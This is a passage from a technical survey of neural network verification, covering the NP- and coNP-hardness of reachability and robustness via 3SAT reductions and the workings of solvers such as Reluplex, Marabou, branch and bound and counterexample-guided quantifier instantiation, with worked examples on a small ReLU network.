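The network has one input for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause A ∨ B ∨ C, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one is 1. For a negated variable, we replace a with 1 − a, so the other clause, ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C, becomes 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1). The network adds the two values, and the output constraint requires the sum to be 2. For example, a = b = 0 and c = 1 gives 2, while a = b = 1 and c = 0 gives 1.

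However, the inputs can be any real numbers. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, whatever the formula. To rule this out, the network also computes ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 for each input r. This equals |r − 0.5| − 0.5, which is 0 only at r = 0 and r = 1. The complete reachability problem is:

```
y   = 2 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)
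z_r = ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5     for r = a, b, c

Is there an input with y = 2 and z_a = z_b = z_c = 0?
```

A 3SAT formula can be translated into a reachability problem for a neural network, with solutions that are exactly the truth assignments satisfying the formula. The network has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the translation takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for reachability would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time too.

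Sälzer and Lange corrected the second gadget. The 2017 proof used ReLU(δ − r) + ReLU(r + δ − 1), for a small δ, and required the result to lie between 0 and δ. This was meant to force r to be within δ of 0 or 1, but every r between 0 and 1 meets the requirement. At r = 0.5, for instance, the result is 0. The translation therefore accepted the input with 0.5 everywhere and treated every formula as satisfiable. Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget differently in a longer version of their paper, though Sälzer and Lange report that this version still lacks the bound on the length of the counterexample.

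Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases all come from a set {−c, 0, d}, for any positive rational c and d.

Trained networks may be far from these worst cases, which are built to encode puzzles. A 2026 result by Soltanalian, cited by Wurm, partly addresses this objection. Even when small random noise is added to every weight and bias, no complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm. This does not show that trained networks are hard to verify, because they are not puzzle-encoding networks with noise added.

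### From general constraints to robustness balls

The translation above leaves the inputs free and constrains several outputs, while a robustness query has a ball of inputs and one condition on the class. So does the hardness carry over? It does, by way of the construction that Sälzer and Lange use for networks with one hidden layer. For the example formula, define the score

s = 1.5 − |a − 0.5| − |b − 0.5| − |c − 0.5| + ReLU(1 − a − b − c) + ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

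where each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is the cube of inputs between 0 and 1. At its centre the score is 1.5, so the class is positive. The three absolute values add up to 1.5 only at the corners of the cube, so elsewhere the score is above 0. At a corner, the score is the number of clauses that the corner makes false. The network is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no solution. Here (0, 0, 1) and five other corners have score 0, so the network is not robust.

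Rescaling the inputs in the first layer turns this ball into one with any other centre and radius, so checking small balls is no easier in the worst case. The construction also fills a gap in Wurm's 2024 paper, which lists local robustness as coNP-complete but uses a "ball" of infinite radius in its chain of reductions.

### Universal properties are coNP-complete

A universal property fails when a counterexample exists, and a short certificate can prove that one does. Robustness is therefore in coNP and, by the construction above, coNP-complete. The other universal properties from the previous section are in coNP for the same reason. If a property involves two copies of a network, the certificate contains one pattern for each copy, so it only doubles in length.

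A network from Wurm's 2026 paper proves hardness for many of them at once. For a 3SAT formula with m clauses, he builds a ReLU network M that counts the satisfied clauses when all inputs are 0 or 1. At any other input, M is at most the count at the corner found by rounding the coordinates. When every input is 0.5, M is 0. Now let g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)). If the formula has no solution, g is 0 everywhere. If it has one, g is 1 at some corner and still 0 at the centre of the cube. Each of these statements is then true exactly when the formula has no solution:

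- The network g is equivalent to a network that always outputs 0.
- The output of g reveals nothing about its inputs, all of which are secret (non-interference).
- The output ReLU(g − t) never falls as the extra input t rises from 0 to 1 (monotonicity).
- The score 0.5 − g stays positive on the whole cube (local robustness).
- The output g changes by at most 0.5 between any two inputs within distance 0.5 of each other (global robustness).

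In the robustness example, the lowest score is either 0.5 or −0.5, so the proof works whether or not a score of exactly 0 counts as robust. For an unsolvable formula, g is 0 everywhere, so the ball can have any shape as long as it contains the cube. The hardness result therefore holds for every distance in common use.

Wurm's 2024 paper classifies robustness properties by the distance they use. The table below combines its results for ReLU networks with what the network g adds. A Lipschitz bound L around a point means the output changes by at most L times the distance from that point.

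| Property at one input | Largest change | Sum of changes | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class throughout the ball | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Output changes by at most δ | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Lipschitz bound L | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

The entries for the Lipschitz bound rely on g because the 2024 proof does not work as printed. That proof uses a clause-counting network directly and sets L = 2m − 1. The formula made of all eight possible clauses on three variables is a counterexample. It is unsatisfiable and gives L = 15, but the network violates this bound because its output rises at a rate of 24 from near the centre towards each corner. With g, L = 1 works when distance is measured by the largest change in any input, and L = 1/n works when it is measured by the sum of the changes over n inputs, a case that the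 2024 paper lists as open.

The 2024 paper's proof of membership in coNP also fails for Euclidean distance, because linear inequalities no longer define the ball. But a different certificate works for the class. For each on/off pattern, the inputs that produce it and have a score of at most 0 form a region with flat sides. The network is not robust if the point nearest to the centre in one of these regions is within distance ε. That point solves linear equations with rational coefficients, so its coordinates are rational and short. In the small network, the point is (1.1, 0.7). Its squared distance from (1, 1) is 1/10, which we can compare with ε² even though the distance is irrational.

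If all activations are the identity, there are no patterns to guess and the network is a single affine map. A counterexample must violate one of the linear output conditions, so solving one linear program per condition decides whether a counterexample exists. Wurm shows that, for these networks and both linear distances, all the properties in the table are in P, as are reachability and equivalence.

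### Reducing any linear condition to one inequality

Every query without quantifiers can be reduced to reachability with a single output inequality. Isac and colleagues take any output condition built from linear comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and construct a network with one output and one extra input e, where 0 < e ≤ 1. The original query has a solution exactly when the new network's output can be at least 0. The new network's size is linear in the combined size of the original network and the condition.

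The construction adds neurons for each part of the condition. A comparison t ≥ 0 becomes a neuron with value t. If two parts have values p and q, their conjunction becomes −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q), which is at least 0 exactly when both p and q are. The negation of p ≥ 0 becomes −p − e, which is at least 0 for some positive e exactly when p is negative.

However, the rule for negation fails when applied to a conjunction. Isac and colleagues express "a ≥ 0 or b ≥ 0" using "not" and "and". At a = b = −0.1 and e = 0.2, both comparisons are false, but their construction outputs 0 and so accepts the input. The theorem still holds if we first push every "not" inward to the comparisons and translate "or" as a maximum, p + ReLU(q − p). For example, the small network's score s can be above 1 or at most −1 exactly when max(s − 1 − e, −s − 1) can be at least 0.

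### What each alternation adds

Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy, so each further alternation raises the complexity by one level. Wurm applies this theorem to properties of networks. The variables for the neurons add no blocks because they share the quantifier of the inputs that determine them.

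The backdoor trigger property, "there is a patch such that every image with the patch gets class k", thus has two blocks and is at level two. Wurm proves that the property is complete for that level when the patch values come from a finite list, as pixel values do. He reduces from the problem of deciding whether some truth values for one group of variables make a 3SAT formula unsatisfiable in the remaining variables. The patch sets the inputs for the first group to 0 or 1. The network compares M with the constant m − 0.5 and outputs the target class when M is smaller. A patch therefore forces the target class exactly when no values of the remaining variables satisfy all m clauses.

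A backdoor scanner therefore cannot use polynomially many robustness queries instead of searching over patches, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a low level, which most complexity theorists think is unlikely.

If the patch can contain any real numbers, the problem is still at level two or below, but it is an open question whether it is complete for that level. Wurm's reduction fails because an input of 0.5 makes a variable and its negation both count as false. For example, the clause A ∨ ¬A ∨ A is true for both values of A, so no patch of 0 or 1 forces the target class, but a patch of 0.5 does because M is then 0.

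A formula's quantifier pattern gives only an upper limit on how hard a particular property is to decide. Deciding surjectivity is in NP for ReLU networks with a single output, although its pattern, "for all, there exists", suggests level two. Such a network is continuous, so it takes every value exactly when its output is unbounded both above and below. Two on/off patterns, one for each direction, certify this, and linear programming can check them. In the small network, x1 + x2 − 1 grows without limit where only the first ReLU is on, and −x1 + 3·x2 − 1 falls without limit where both are on. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that deciding surjectivity is also NP-hard.

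### Uncertain weights

All these results assume known weights. Suppose instead that each stored weight may differ slightly from its intended value, as in analog hardware, and ask whether some permitted weights and some permitted input lead to an output in a forbidden set. With exact weights and identity activations this question is in P. With uncertain weights it is ∃R-complete, by Theorem 6.4 of Wurm's 2026 paper, because an uncertain weight times a neuron's value is a product of two unknowns. The problem stays ∃R-hard even when all of the following hold:

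- Each weight varies independently within its own interval.
- The network uses each stored weight on at most two connections.
- No weight deviates by more than p^(−c), where p is the number of weights and c is any constant chosen in advance.
- The forbidden set is given by linear equations between outputs.

Stricter manufacturing tolerances therefore do not make the worst case easier. The result also holds for ReLU networks. Deciding whether every permitted combination is safe for these networks is the opposite problem, and it is complete for the class of complements of ∃R problems, even when safety is defined by a single strict linear inequality.

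The second condition matters because the proof uses some weights twice, once to multiply a neuron's value and once to output the weight itself. Convolutional layers reuse weights in this way. Wurm leaves open the cases where each weight appears on only one connection or only one weight is uncertain. The paper dates from September 2026, and Wurm discloses that he used a language model to draft arguments and checked every proof himself.

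Replacing real arithmetic with fixed-width numbers changes the classes too, in some cases to PSPACE-hard.

### Few inputs, many layers

The translations from 3SAT need one input per variable, so they do not rule out fast verification for networks with few inputs. If such a network is also shallow, verification is easy because relatively few on/off patterns of its neurons can occur. Each pattern that occurs corresponds to a region of the input space, and a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of n neurons each has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For example, with two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 ReLUs, 300 lines cut the plane into at most 45,151 regions, far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable patterns. An algorithm can enumerate the regions and solve a linear program for each, which takes polynomial time when d and ℓ are fixed.

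Froese and colleagues prove that this simple method is close to the best possible for deciding whether a network's output is ever positive. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3SAT requires exponential time, the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to d for any fixed number of layers. Testing injectivity with one hidden layer is an exception, because a known algorithm takes (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial in n whose exponent does not depend on d. Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm for testing injectivity in deeper networks can keep the exponent of n independent of d.

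If the number of layers can grow, a single input is enough for NP-hardness. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. The proof encodes a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of that input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "A false, B false, C true" becomes 0.331 in base 4, or 61/64.

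With the base-4 digits 1 and 3, the codes that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2 and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so the network's output can change gradually in the gap. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2 and a ReLU network is continuous. The network reads the digits one after another and evaluates the clauses as it goes.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, and the network has to reject them. Bournez and colleagues build a block with two neurons per layer that, after n repetitions, outputs 0 only for inputs very close to one of the 2^n codes. Carrying this result to the output takes one extra neuron per layer. If the input is guaranteed to be a valid code, three neurons per layer are enough for NP-hardness. With one neuron per layer, the problem is in P because the output can only rise or only fall as the input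 grows, and it has few linear pieces. For arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1, the complexity with two or three neurons per layer is open.

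## Complete procedures for purely universal properties

Negating a universal property leaves only existential variables, even when the property involves two copies of the network, so a solver can search for a counterexample without reasoning about quantifiers. Practical solvers try to settle many on/off patterns of the ReLUs at once. Checking every pattern separately would also complete the search, but it would spend time on ReLUs that don't affect the answer.

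### Simplex with ReLU constraints

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a SAT engine, which chooses truth values for the parts of a formula joined by "and", "or" and "not", with a theory solver, which checks whether the resulting arithmetic constraints have a common solution. If the formula expresses each ReLU with an "or", the SAT engine has to choose a side of that "or" for every neuron. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) found this practical only for very small networks. The Reluplex solver instead handles ReLUs in the theory solver and delays choosing sides for as long as possible.

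Reluplex extends the simplex method, which handles linear constraints. Simplex stores a value and bounds for every variable, and equations that express some variables (the basic ones) in terms of the others. The values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds. If a basic variable is out of bounds, simplex searches its equation for another variable that can move it back toward its bound without leaving its own bounds. Simplex then solves the equation for that variable, which swaps the roles of the two, and moves the first one back to its bound. If there is no such variable, the constraints have no solution.

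Reluplex uses two variables for each ReLU, one for the value that enters it and one for its output. For the small network, with z1 and z2 as the entering values, the search for a counterexample is:

```
z1 = x1 + x2          h1 = ReLU(z1)
z2 = x1 − x2          h2 = ReLU(z2)
s  = h1 − 2·h2 − 1    s ≤ 0,  x1 and x2 in the ball
```

Simplex first solves the linear part and ignores the two ReLU constraints. If the linear part has no solution, neither does the whole problem. Otherwise, the solution may violate a ReLU constraint, which Reluplex repairs by changing h to match z or z to match h. The repair can push another variable out of bounds, so simplex runs again. In the version Albarghouthi presents, once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU more than a fixed number of times, it splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 with h = z and z ≤ 0 with h = 0.

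### The small network at ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.3

At ε = 0.2, the interval bounds from the first section show that the first ReLU is always on, so h1 = z1. The second ReLU can be on or off, because z2 lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

Simplex might propose x1 = x2 = 0.8 and h2 = 0.3, which gives s = 0. Since z2 = 0, h2 should be 0 as well. Repairing it raises s to 0.6, simplex brings s back down by returning h2 to 0.3, and the two steps can undo each other forever. Reluplex therefore splits on the second ReLU:

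- **Off:** s = x1 + x2 − 1. At (0.8, 0.8) the score is 0.6. Lowering it requires a smaller x1 or x2, but both are at their lower bounds.
- **On:** s = −x1 + 3·x2 − 1. At (1.2, 0.8) the score is 0.2. Lowering it requires a larger x1 or a smaller x2, but both are at their bounds.

Neither case has a solution, so the answer is UNSAT. The smaller of the two minima is 0.2, as in the hand calculation.

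At ε = 0.3 a counterexample exists, but repairs alone may never find it. Suppose simplex sets x1 = x2 = 0.7 and h2 = 0.2, and Reluplex repairs the ReLU by raising z2 to 0.2, which moves x1 to 0.9. The score is now 0.2. Simplex then raises h2 to 0.3, the next repair moves x1 to 1, and the score falls to 0.1. The following round gives 0.05, and because each round only halves the score, it never reaches 0.

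After a split, the case where the ReLU is on takes one step. At (0.7, 0.7) the formula for s gives 0.4, and raising x1 to 1.1 brings it to 0. Reluplex can stop there because the search requires only s ≤ 0. If simplex continues to minimize s, it reaches (1.3, 0.7), where s = −0.2.

### Why the search ends

Simplex could itself loop forever. Albarghouthi's version avoids this with Bland's rule, which always picks the first suitable variable in a fixed order. Under this rule, simplex never returns to the same set of basic variables, and since there are finitely many such sets, it must terminate. Katz and colleagues call the simplex rules complete in the weaker sense that some sequence of steps always leads to an answer, though a particular run ends only if the solver picks suitable steps.

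Reluplex terminates because its search tree is finite and it does a finite amount of work between splits. The limit on repairs ensures that it calls simplex only finitely often between splits. Each split settles one more ReLU, so with n ReLUs no branch has more than n splits and the tree has at most 2^n leaves. At a leaf where every ReLU is settled, no repairs remain and simplex solves the remaining linear program exactly.

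Reluplex's answer is also correct. It returns SAT only when the values satisfy every constraint, and UNSAT only when both cases of every split fail. The two cases of a split together cover all its inputs. This argument assumes exact rational arithmetic, but most solvers use floating-point arithmetic. The problem is NP-hard, so the bound of 2^n leaves is expected.

### Marabou and learning from conflicts

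Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, which repairs ReLUs one at a time. Its default procedure now adds up the amounts by which the current values violate the ReLU constraints and uses a partly random search to bring the sum to 0 (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). If the search fails, Marabou splits on the ReLU that affects the sum most. The termination argument still applies as long as the search in each case stops after finitely many moves.

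Marabou also reduces the work needed for each split. It introduces a variable a = h2 − z2 at the start, with a ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0. The "on" case is then a ≤ 0 and the "off" case is h2 ≤ 0, so a split changes one bound and adds no equation. Wu and colleagues report that this more than halved the running time of their simplex engine.

When a case has no solution, the solver can record which splits caused the conflict. Suppose that in a network with 300 ReLUs, x enters neuron A and x − 1 enters neuron B. A cannot be off while B is on, because that would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1. The solver can add the clause "A on or B off", which rules out 2^298 patterns. The clause follows from the original formula, so adding it cannot remove a counterexample.

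Shorter clauses exclude more patterns. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a modern SAT solver and derives each clause from the proof that a case is impossible. If the solver makes twenty splits but the proof uses only two, the clause includes only those two.

### Branch and bound

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows that Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet, are both forms of branch and bound. This method computes a lower bound on the score over a region of inputs. If the bound is positive, the region contains no counterexample and the solver discards it. Otherwise the solver looks for an input with a score of at most 0 and, if it finds none, splits the region and repeats these steps on each part.

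A tighter bound saves splits. Suppose the value z entering a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Reluplex's linear approximation of the output h consists of h ≥ z, h ≥ 0 and h ≤ u. Planet replaces h ≤ u with the line h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), which leaves a triangle of possible pairs (z, h). For the second neuron at ε = 0.2, the line is h2 ≤ (z2 + 0.4)/2, and therefore:

```
s = x1 + x2 − 2·h2 − 1
  ≥ x1 + x2 − (x1 − x2 + 0.4) − 1
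  = 2·x2 − 1.4  ≥  0.2
```

The triangle thus proves robustness without a split, while Reluplex's approximation gives −0.2, the same as interval arithmetic. The triangle gives the exact minimum for this network, but in larger networks it usually gives a lower value because the errors of many neurons add up.

The same triangle appears in mixed-integer programming, which extends linear programming with variables restricted to whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For the second neuron, the constraints h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2, h2 ≤ 0.4·d and h2 ≤ z2 + 0.4·(1 − d) describe the ReLU exactly. If we let d take any value from 0 to 1, adding the last two constraints gives 2·h2 ≤ z2 + 0.4, which is Planet's line.

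### When cheap bounds miss a contradiction

Bound propagation is faster than solving a linear program for every region. It works back from the output to the inputs, replacing each undecided ReLU with a single line. It uses Planet's line where the calculation requires an upper bound on h, and h ≥ α·z for some α between 0 and 1 where it requires a lower bound. The result is a linear function of the inputs, such as 2·x2 − 1.4, whose minimum over a box is at a corner determined by the signs of its coefficients.

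*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) runs this calculation for many regions in parallel on a graphics processor and adjusts the α values by gradient descent. These values also affect the bounds on intermediate neurons, so the result can be tighter than that of a linear program in which those bounds are fixed.

However, Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with bound propagation alone is incomplete. Their counterexample has two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and the output f is the first minus the second. The claim is that f ≥ 0 for x between −1 and 1, which is true because f is always 0. Splitting on both neurons, with "off" meaning x < 0, gives four cases:

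| First neuron | Second neuron | f | Lower bound | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 | 0 | yes |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | yes |
| off | on | −x | −1 | no |
| on | off | x | −1 | no |

The solver is now stuck, with a bound of −1 and no neuron left to split. Bound propagation used the splits to pick a formula for f but then minimized it over the whole interval, without the conditions x < 0 and x ≥ 0. A linear program includes both conditions and detects the contradiction. (If the solver had split only the second neuron, suitable values of α would have given a bound of 0 in both cases, but completeness cannot depend on a lucky order of splits.)

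Xu and colleagues conclude that the search is complete if linear programming detects every impossible leaf. Their proof assumes that bound propagation is exact on the remaining leaves, which is wrong because bound propagation ignores the constraints that define a leaf. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, so it equals x on the leaf where x > 0. Bound propagation minimizes x over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and gets −1, although the true values on that leaf are all positive.

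The search is complete if the solver runs a linear program with all the split conditions on every leaf that bound propagation does not settle, and uses it to minimize the output as well as to check for contradictions. Xu and colleagues' method calls a linear-programming solver for bounds when propagation stalls or no neurons are left to split. The search then must end because the number of activation patterns is finite.

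### Choosing the next split from a false counterexample

When a bound is too low to prove the property, the input where it is lowest can help choose the next split. For the small network at ε = 0.3, the linear bound is 2·x2 − 1.6, with a minimum of −0.2. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) finds a minimizing input by taking the upper end of the range for each input with a negative coefficient and the lower end for every other input. Here this gives (0.7, 0.7).

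The network's actual score at that input is 0.4, so the counterexample is false. The difference of 0.6 comes entirely from the second neuron, where Planet's line allows h2 = 0.3 instead of the true value of 0, and the output weight doubles the error. When the solver splits on this neuron, it discards the "off" case because the lower bound there is 0.4. The "on" case has its lowest bound at (1.3, 0.7), where the true score is also −0.2, so this counterexample is real.

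When many neurons are undecided, the solver can use the false counterexample to find where the approximation fails. Li and colleagues give an example of two neurons with equal weights, one with inputs ranging from −2 to 18 and the other from −4 to 4. At the false counterexample, the inputs are 8 and 0, and the line overestimates the first neuron's output by 1 and the second's by 2. Their method therefore splits the second neuron, whereas a rule that picks the widest range would split the first. A good choice shortens the search, but the solver still has to detect contradictory splits.

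### Splitting the input box instead

A solver can also cut the ball of inputs into smaller boxes. If the smallest score is above 0, this eventually proves robustness, even with interval arithmetic. On a box of width w, both h1 and h2 vary by at most 2w, so the interval for the small network's score is at most 6w wide. At ε = 0.2 the true score is at least 0.2 everywhere, so boxes narrower than 1/30 are enough. Halving each side of the ball four times gives 256 boxes of width 0.025. The same subdivision of an image with 784 pixels would give 16^784 boxes, which is one reason most solvers split on neurons instead. When Marabou divides a query among parallel workers, by default it cuts the input box only if the network has at most ten inputs.

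If the smallest score is exactly 0, the search may never end. At ε = 1/4, the small network satisfies s ≥ 0, with s = 0 at the corner (1.25, 0.75). For a box of width w at that corner, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −w, which is negative for any box size. Linear bounds avoid the problem here because both ReLUs are on near the corner, which makes the bound exact.

Repeatedly halving the input interval can fail to prove a true claim. Take the claim that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is never negative for x between −1 and 2. Halving only makes cuts at points −1 + 3k/2^m, where k and m are whole numbers, and none of these is 0. One interval, from −p to q, therefore always has 0 strictly inside it. Both neurons are undecided there, and the best linear bound is −pq/(p + q), which is negative. Splitting on the two neurons settles the same claim with at most four linear programs. Bunel and colleagues'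 general algorithm stops when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum are close enough, which can leave the sign undecided when the minimum is exactly 0.

### Certificates that a separate program can check

A SAT answer comes with a counterexample, but an UNSAT answer needs a longer argument, which Marabou can write out as a tree with one node for each case it considered. At each leaf, a list of multipliers combines the linear equations into a single equation that the variables' bounds contradict. At ε = 0.2, the tree for the small network needs one split:

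```
Neuron 2 off:  x1 + x2 − s = 1
               but the bounds make the left side at least 1.6
Neuron 2 on:   s + x1 − 3·x2 = −1
               but the bounds make the left side at most −1.2
```

A checker only has to add up the equations, compare the bounds and confirm that the two cases cover every possibility. The proof must also justify any bound that the solver derived, such as the one showing that the first neuron is always on. Because robustness is coNP-complete, some robust networks have no short certificate of any kind unless NP equals coNP.

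A termination proof applies to an algorithm with exact arithmetic, while a certificate applies to a single answer from a program that may contain bugs or rounding errors. Picid writes its certificates in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, and Isac and colleagues checked them with Carcara, an independent program that uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic. If Picid detects that a proof step is numerically unsound, it marks the step as a hole.

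In the runs without parallel workers, Carcara finished checking 514 proofs. It accepted 510 (99.2%), found holes in three and rejected one. The paper's text gives a slightly higher acceptance rate of "more than 99.9%". In one case Picid wrongly answered UNSAT where Marabou had answered SAT, and the holes in its proof marked the regions where the error could be. A user who relied on the termination proof alone would have accepted the wrong answer. But a certificate exists only once the solver has finished, so it cannot replace the guarantee that the solver will finish. Picid also produces no certificate for queries it settles during preprocessing.

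Certificates can be very large, since the tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving the property for a network with some neurons removed and their contribution replaced by an interval. For the small network at ε = 0.1, h2 lies between 0 and 0.2, so we can remove the second neuron and let the score be h1 − 1 plus any number from −0.4 to 0. Since h1 is at least 1.8, the score is at least 0.4.

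The certificate then has two parts. One proves the property for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original on the ball. At ε = 0.2 the same replacement causes the false alarm from the first section, so the method has to refine the smaller network and try again. Elboher and colleagues expect this approach to produce shorter proofs, but they describe it as work in progress and leave its evaluation to future work.

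## Counterexample-guided instantiation

Some questions about networks put a "for all" under a "there exists", and the search for a single counterexample cannot settle them. The backdoor trigger is one such question. A version with only one unknown number is easier to follow by hand:

there exists ε ≥ r such that for all (x1, x2) in the ball of radius ε around (1, 1), s(x1, x2) > 0

For the small network, the answer is yes when r is below 1/4 and no otherwise. (Smaller balls lie inside larger ones, so we could answer this particular question by checking ε = r alone. Trigger patches have no such order, so ruling out one patch says little about the others.)

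Quantifier elimination decides formulas of this kind, but it compares every lower bound with every upper bound, and most of those comparisons don't matter. Counterexample-guided instantiation instead replaces the inner variables with a few well-chosen terms. *An Instantiation-Based Approach for Solving Quantified Linear Arithmetic* (Reynolds, King and Kuncak, 2015) proves that one version always terminates with the correct answer for linear real arithmetic (LRA) with one quantifier alternation.

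### The loop

Write the question as "there exists k such that for all x, φ(k, x)", where φ has no quantifiers. In the example, k is ε, x is the pair (x1, x2), and φ is "if x is in the ball, then s > 0". The condition ε ≥ r does not mention x, so we keep it as a fixed constraint on ε. An instance is what remains of φ after we put terms in place of x, and it constrains only k. The loop works as follows:

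1. Start with an empty list of instances.
2. If no k satisfies all the instances, answer "no".
3. Search for a k and an x such that k satisfies all the instances but φ(k, x) is false. If there are none, answer "yes".
4. Otherwise, k is a candidate and x is its counterexample. Use them to choose a term for each inner variable, built from the outer variables.
5. Put the terms into φ, add the resulting instance to the list and return to step 2.

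Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary searches without quantifiers. Step 3 searches for a failing candidate and its counterexample together.

A bad choice of terms in step 4 can keep the loop from ending, but it can't make either answer wrong. If a radius works for every point in its ball, it also works for the point that the terms describe, so it satisfies every instance. Therefore, if no radius satisfies the instances, no radius works. If step 3 finds nothing, every k that satisfies the instances also satisfies φ for all x, and step 2 has already shown that such a k exists.

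### Choosing terms from the bounds

Suppose r = 0.2 and step 3 returns ε = 0.3 with the counterexample (1.3, 0.7). Both ReLUs are on at this point, so the score is −x1 + 3·x2 − 1. We collect the comparisons that make the point a counterexample and solve them for x1. The numbers in brackets are the values of the bounds at the counterexample:

```
lower:  1 − ε ≤ x1      (0.7)
        −x2 < x1        (−0.7)
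        x2 < x1         (0.7)
        3·x2 − 1 ≤ x1   (1.1)
upper:  x1 ≤ 1 + ε      (1.3)
```

The rule of Reynolds and colleagues allows two choices, the lower bound with the greatest value or the upper bound with the least value. Take the upper bound, so that x1 becomes 1 + ε. We substitute this into the other comparisons, leave out duplicates and solve for x2:

```
lower:  1 − ε ≤ x2      (0.7)
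        −1 − ε < x2     (−1.3)
upper:  x2 ≤ (2 + ε)/3  (0.77)
        x2 < 1 + ε      (1.3)
```

This time take the greatest lower bound, 1 − ε. The chosen point is (1 + ε, 1 − ε), a corner of the ball for every ε. The hidden neurons give 2 and 2ε there, so the instance is

1 − 4ε > 0

and ε must be below 1/4. The counterexample was a single point at a single radius, but the instance rules out every radius from 1/4 upwards.

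In step 2, the constraints ε ≥ 0.2 and ε < 1/4 leave candidates such as 0.2. Step 3 searches for any radius below 1/4 with a counterexample and finds none, which confirms all the candidates, including 0.2. The loop returns yes after one instance. For r = 1/4, the same instance contradicts ε ≥ 1/4, so the loop returns no in step 2.

The counterexample does not have to be a corner. At ε = 0.3, the point (1.28, 0.71) also has a negative score, and the same choice of bounds leads to the same instance.

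### Strict bounds

A strict bound such as x2 < x1 excludes its endpoint, so the loop cannot set x1 to x2. Reynolds and colleagues add a symbol δ for a positive number smaller than every positive real number. This δ is unrelated to the output tolerance δ in global robustness. The term is ℓ + δ for a strict lower bound ℓ and u − δ for a strict upper bound u. If two lower bounds have the same value, the strict one counts as greater.

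The example needs δ if we always choose lower bounds. At ε = 0.3, the greatest lower bound is 3·x2 − 1 for x1 and again 1 − ε for x2, so the chosen point is (2 − 3ε, 1 − ε). This point lies in the ball only when 1/4 ≤ ε ≤ 1/2, where its score is 0, so the instance rules out only those radii.

Step 3 might now return ε = 0.6 with the counterexample (1.6, 0.4). Two lower bounds for x1 have the value 0.4, namely 1 − ε and the strict bound x2. The strict one wins, so x1 becomes x2 + δ. The term for x2 is 1 − ε, and the instance is

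1 − 2ε − δ > 0

To remove δ, the solver isolates it, which gives δ < 1 − 2ε. An infinitely small positive number is below 1 − 2ε exactly when 1 − 2ε is positive, so the instance becomes ε < 1/2. Together, the two instances give ε < 1/4, which step 3 confirms. The choice of bounds changed the number of rounds but not the answer.

Reynolds and colleagues also describe a version without δ that uses the midpoint between the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound. If a variable has only lower bounds, the term is the greatest lower bound plus 1. If it has only upper bounds, the term is the least upper bound minus 1.

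### Missing bounds

Inside a ball every input has bounds on both sides. Surjectivity, the property that the network can produce every output, places no limits on the inputs. Its negation has the form that the loop handles:

there exists y such that for all (x1, x2), s(x1, x2) ≠ y

Suppose the first candidate is y = 0, with the counterexample (0.5, 0.5), where s = 0. Only the first ReLU is on, so x1 + x2 − 1 = y. This equation counts as both a lower and an upper bound on x1, so the loop replaces x1 with y + 1 − x2. The condition x1 ≤ x2 becomes x2 ≥ (y + 1)/2. Since x2 has no upper bound, the loop must use this lower bound, which gives the point ((y + 1)/2, (y + 1)/2). The network outputs y at this point whenever y ≥ −1, so the instance leaves only candidates with y < −1.

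The next candidate might be y = −3, with the counterexample (0.5, −0.5). Here only the second ReLU is on, so x1 = x2 − (y + 1)/2. The condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0 gives x2 ≤ (y + 1)/4, and x2 has no lower bound this time. The chosen point is (−(y + 1)/4, (y + 1)/4), and the instance rules out every y below −1. No candidate remains, so the network is surjective.

If a variable has no bounds, the loop sets it to 0. Reynolds and colleagues give the example "for all x and y, x ≤ y", whose counterexamples satisfy x > y. The loop sets x to y + δ, which leaves no condition on y, so it then sets y to 0. The resulting instance, δ ≤ 0, is false, so one round refutes the claim.

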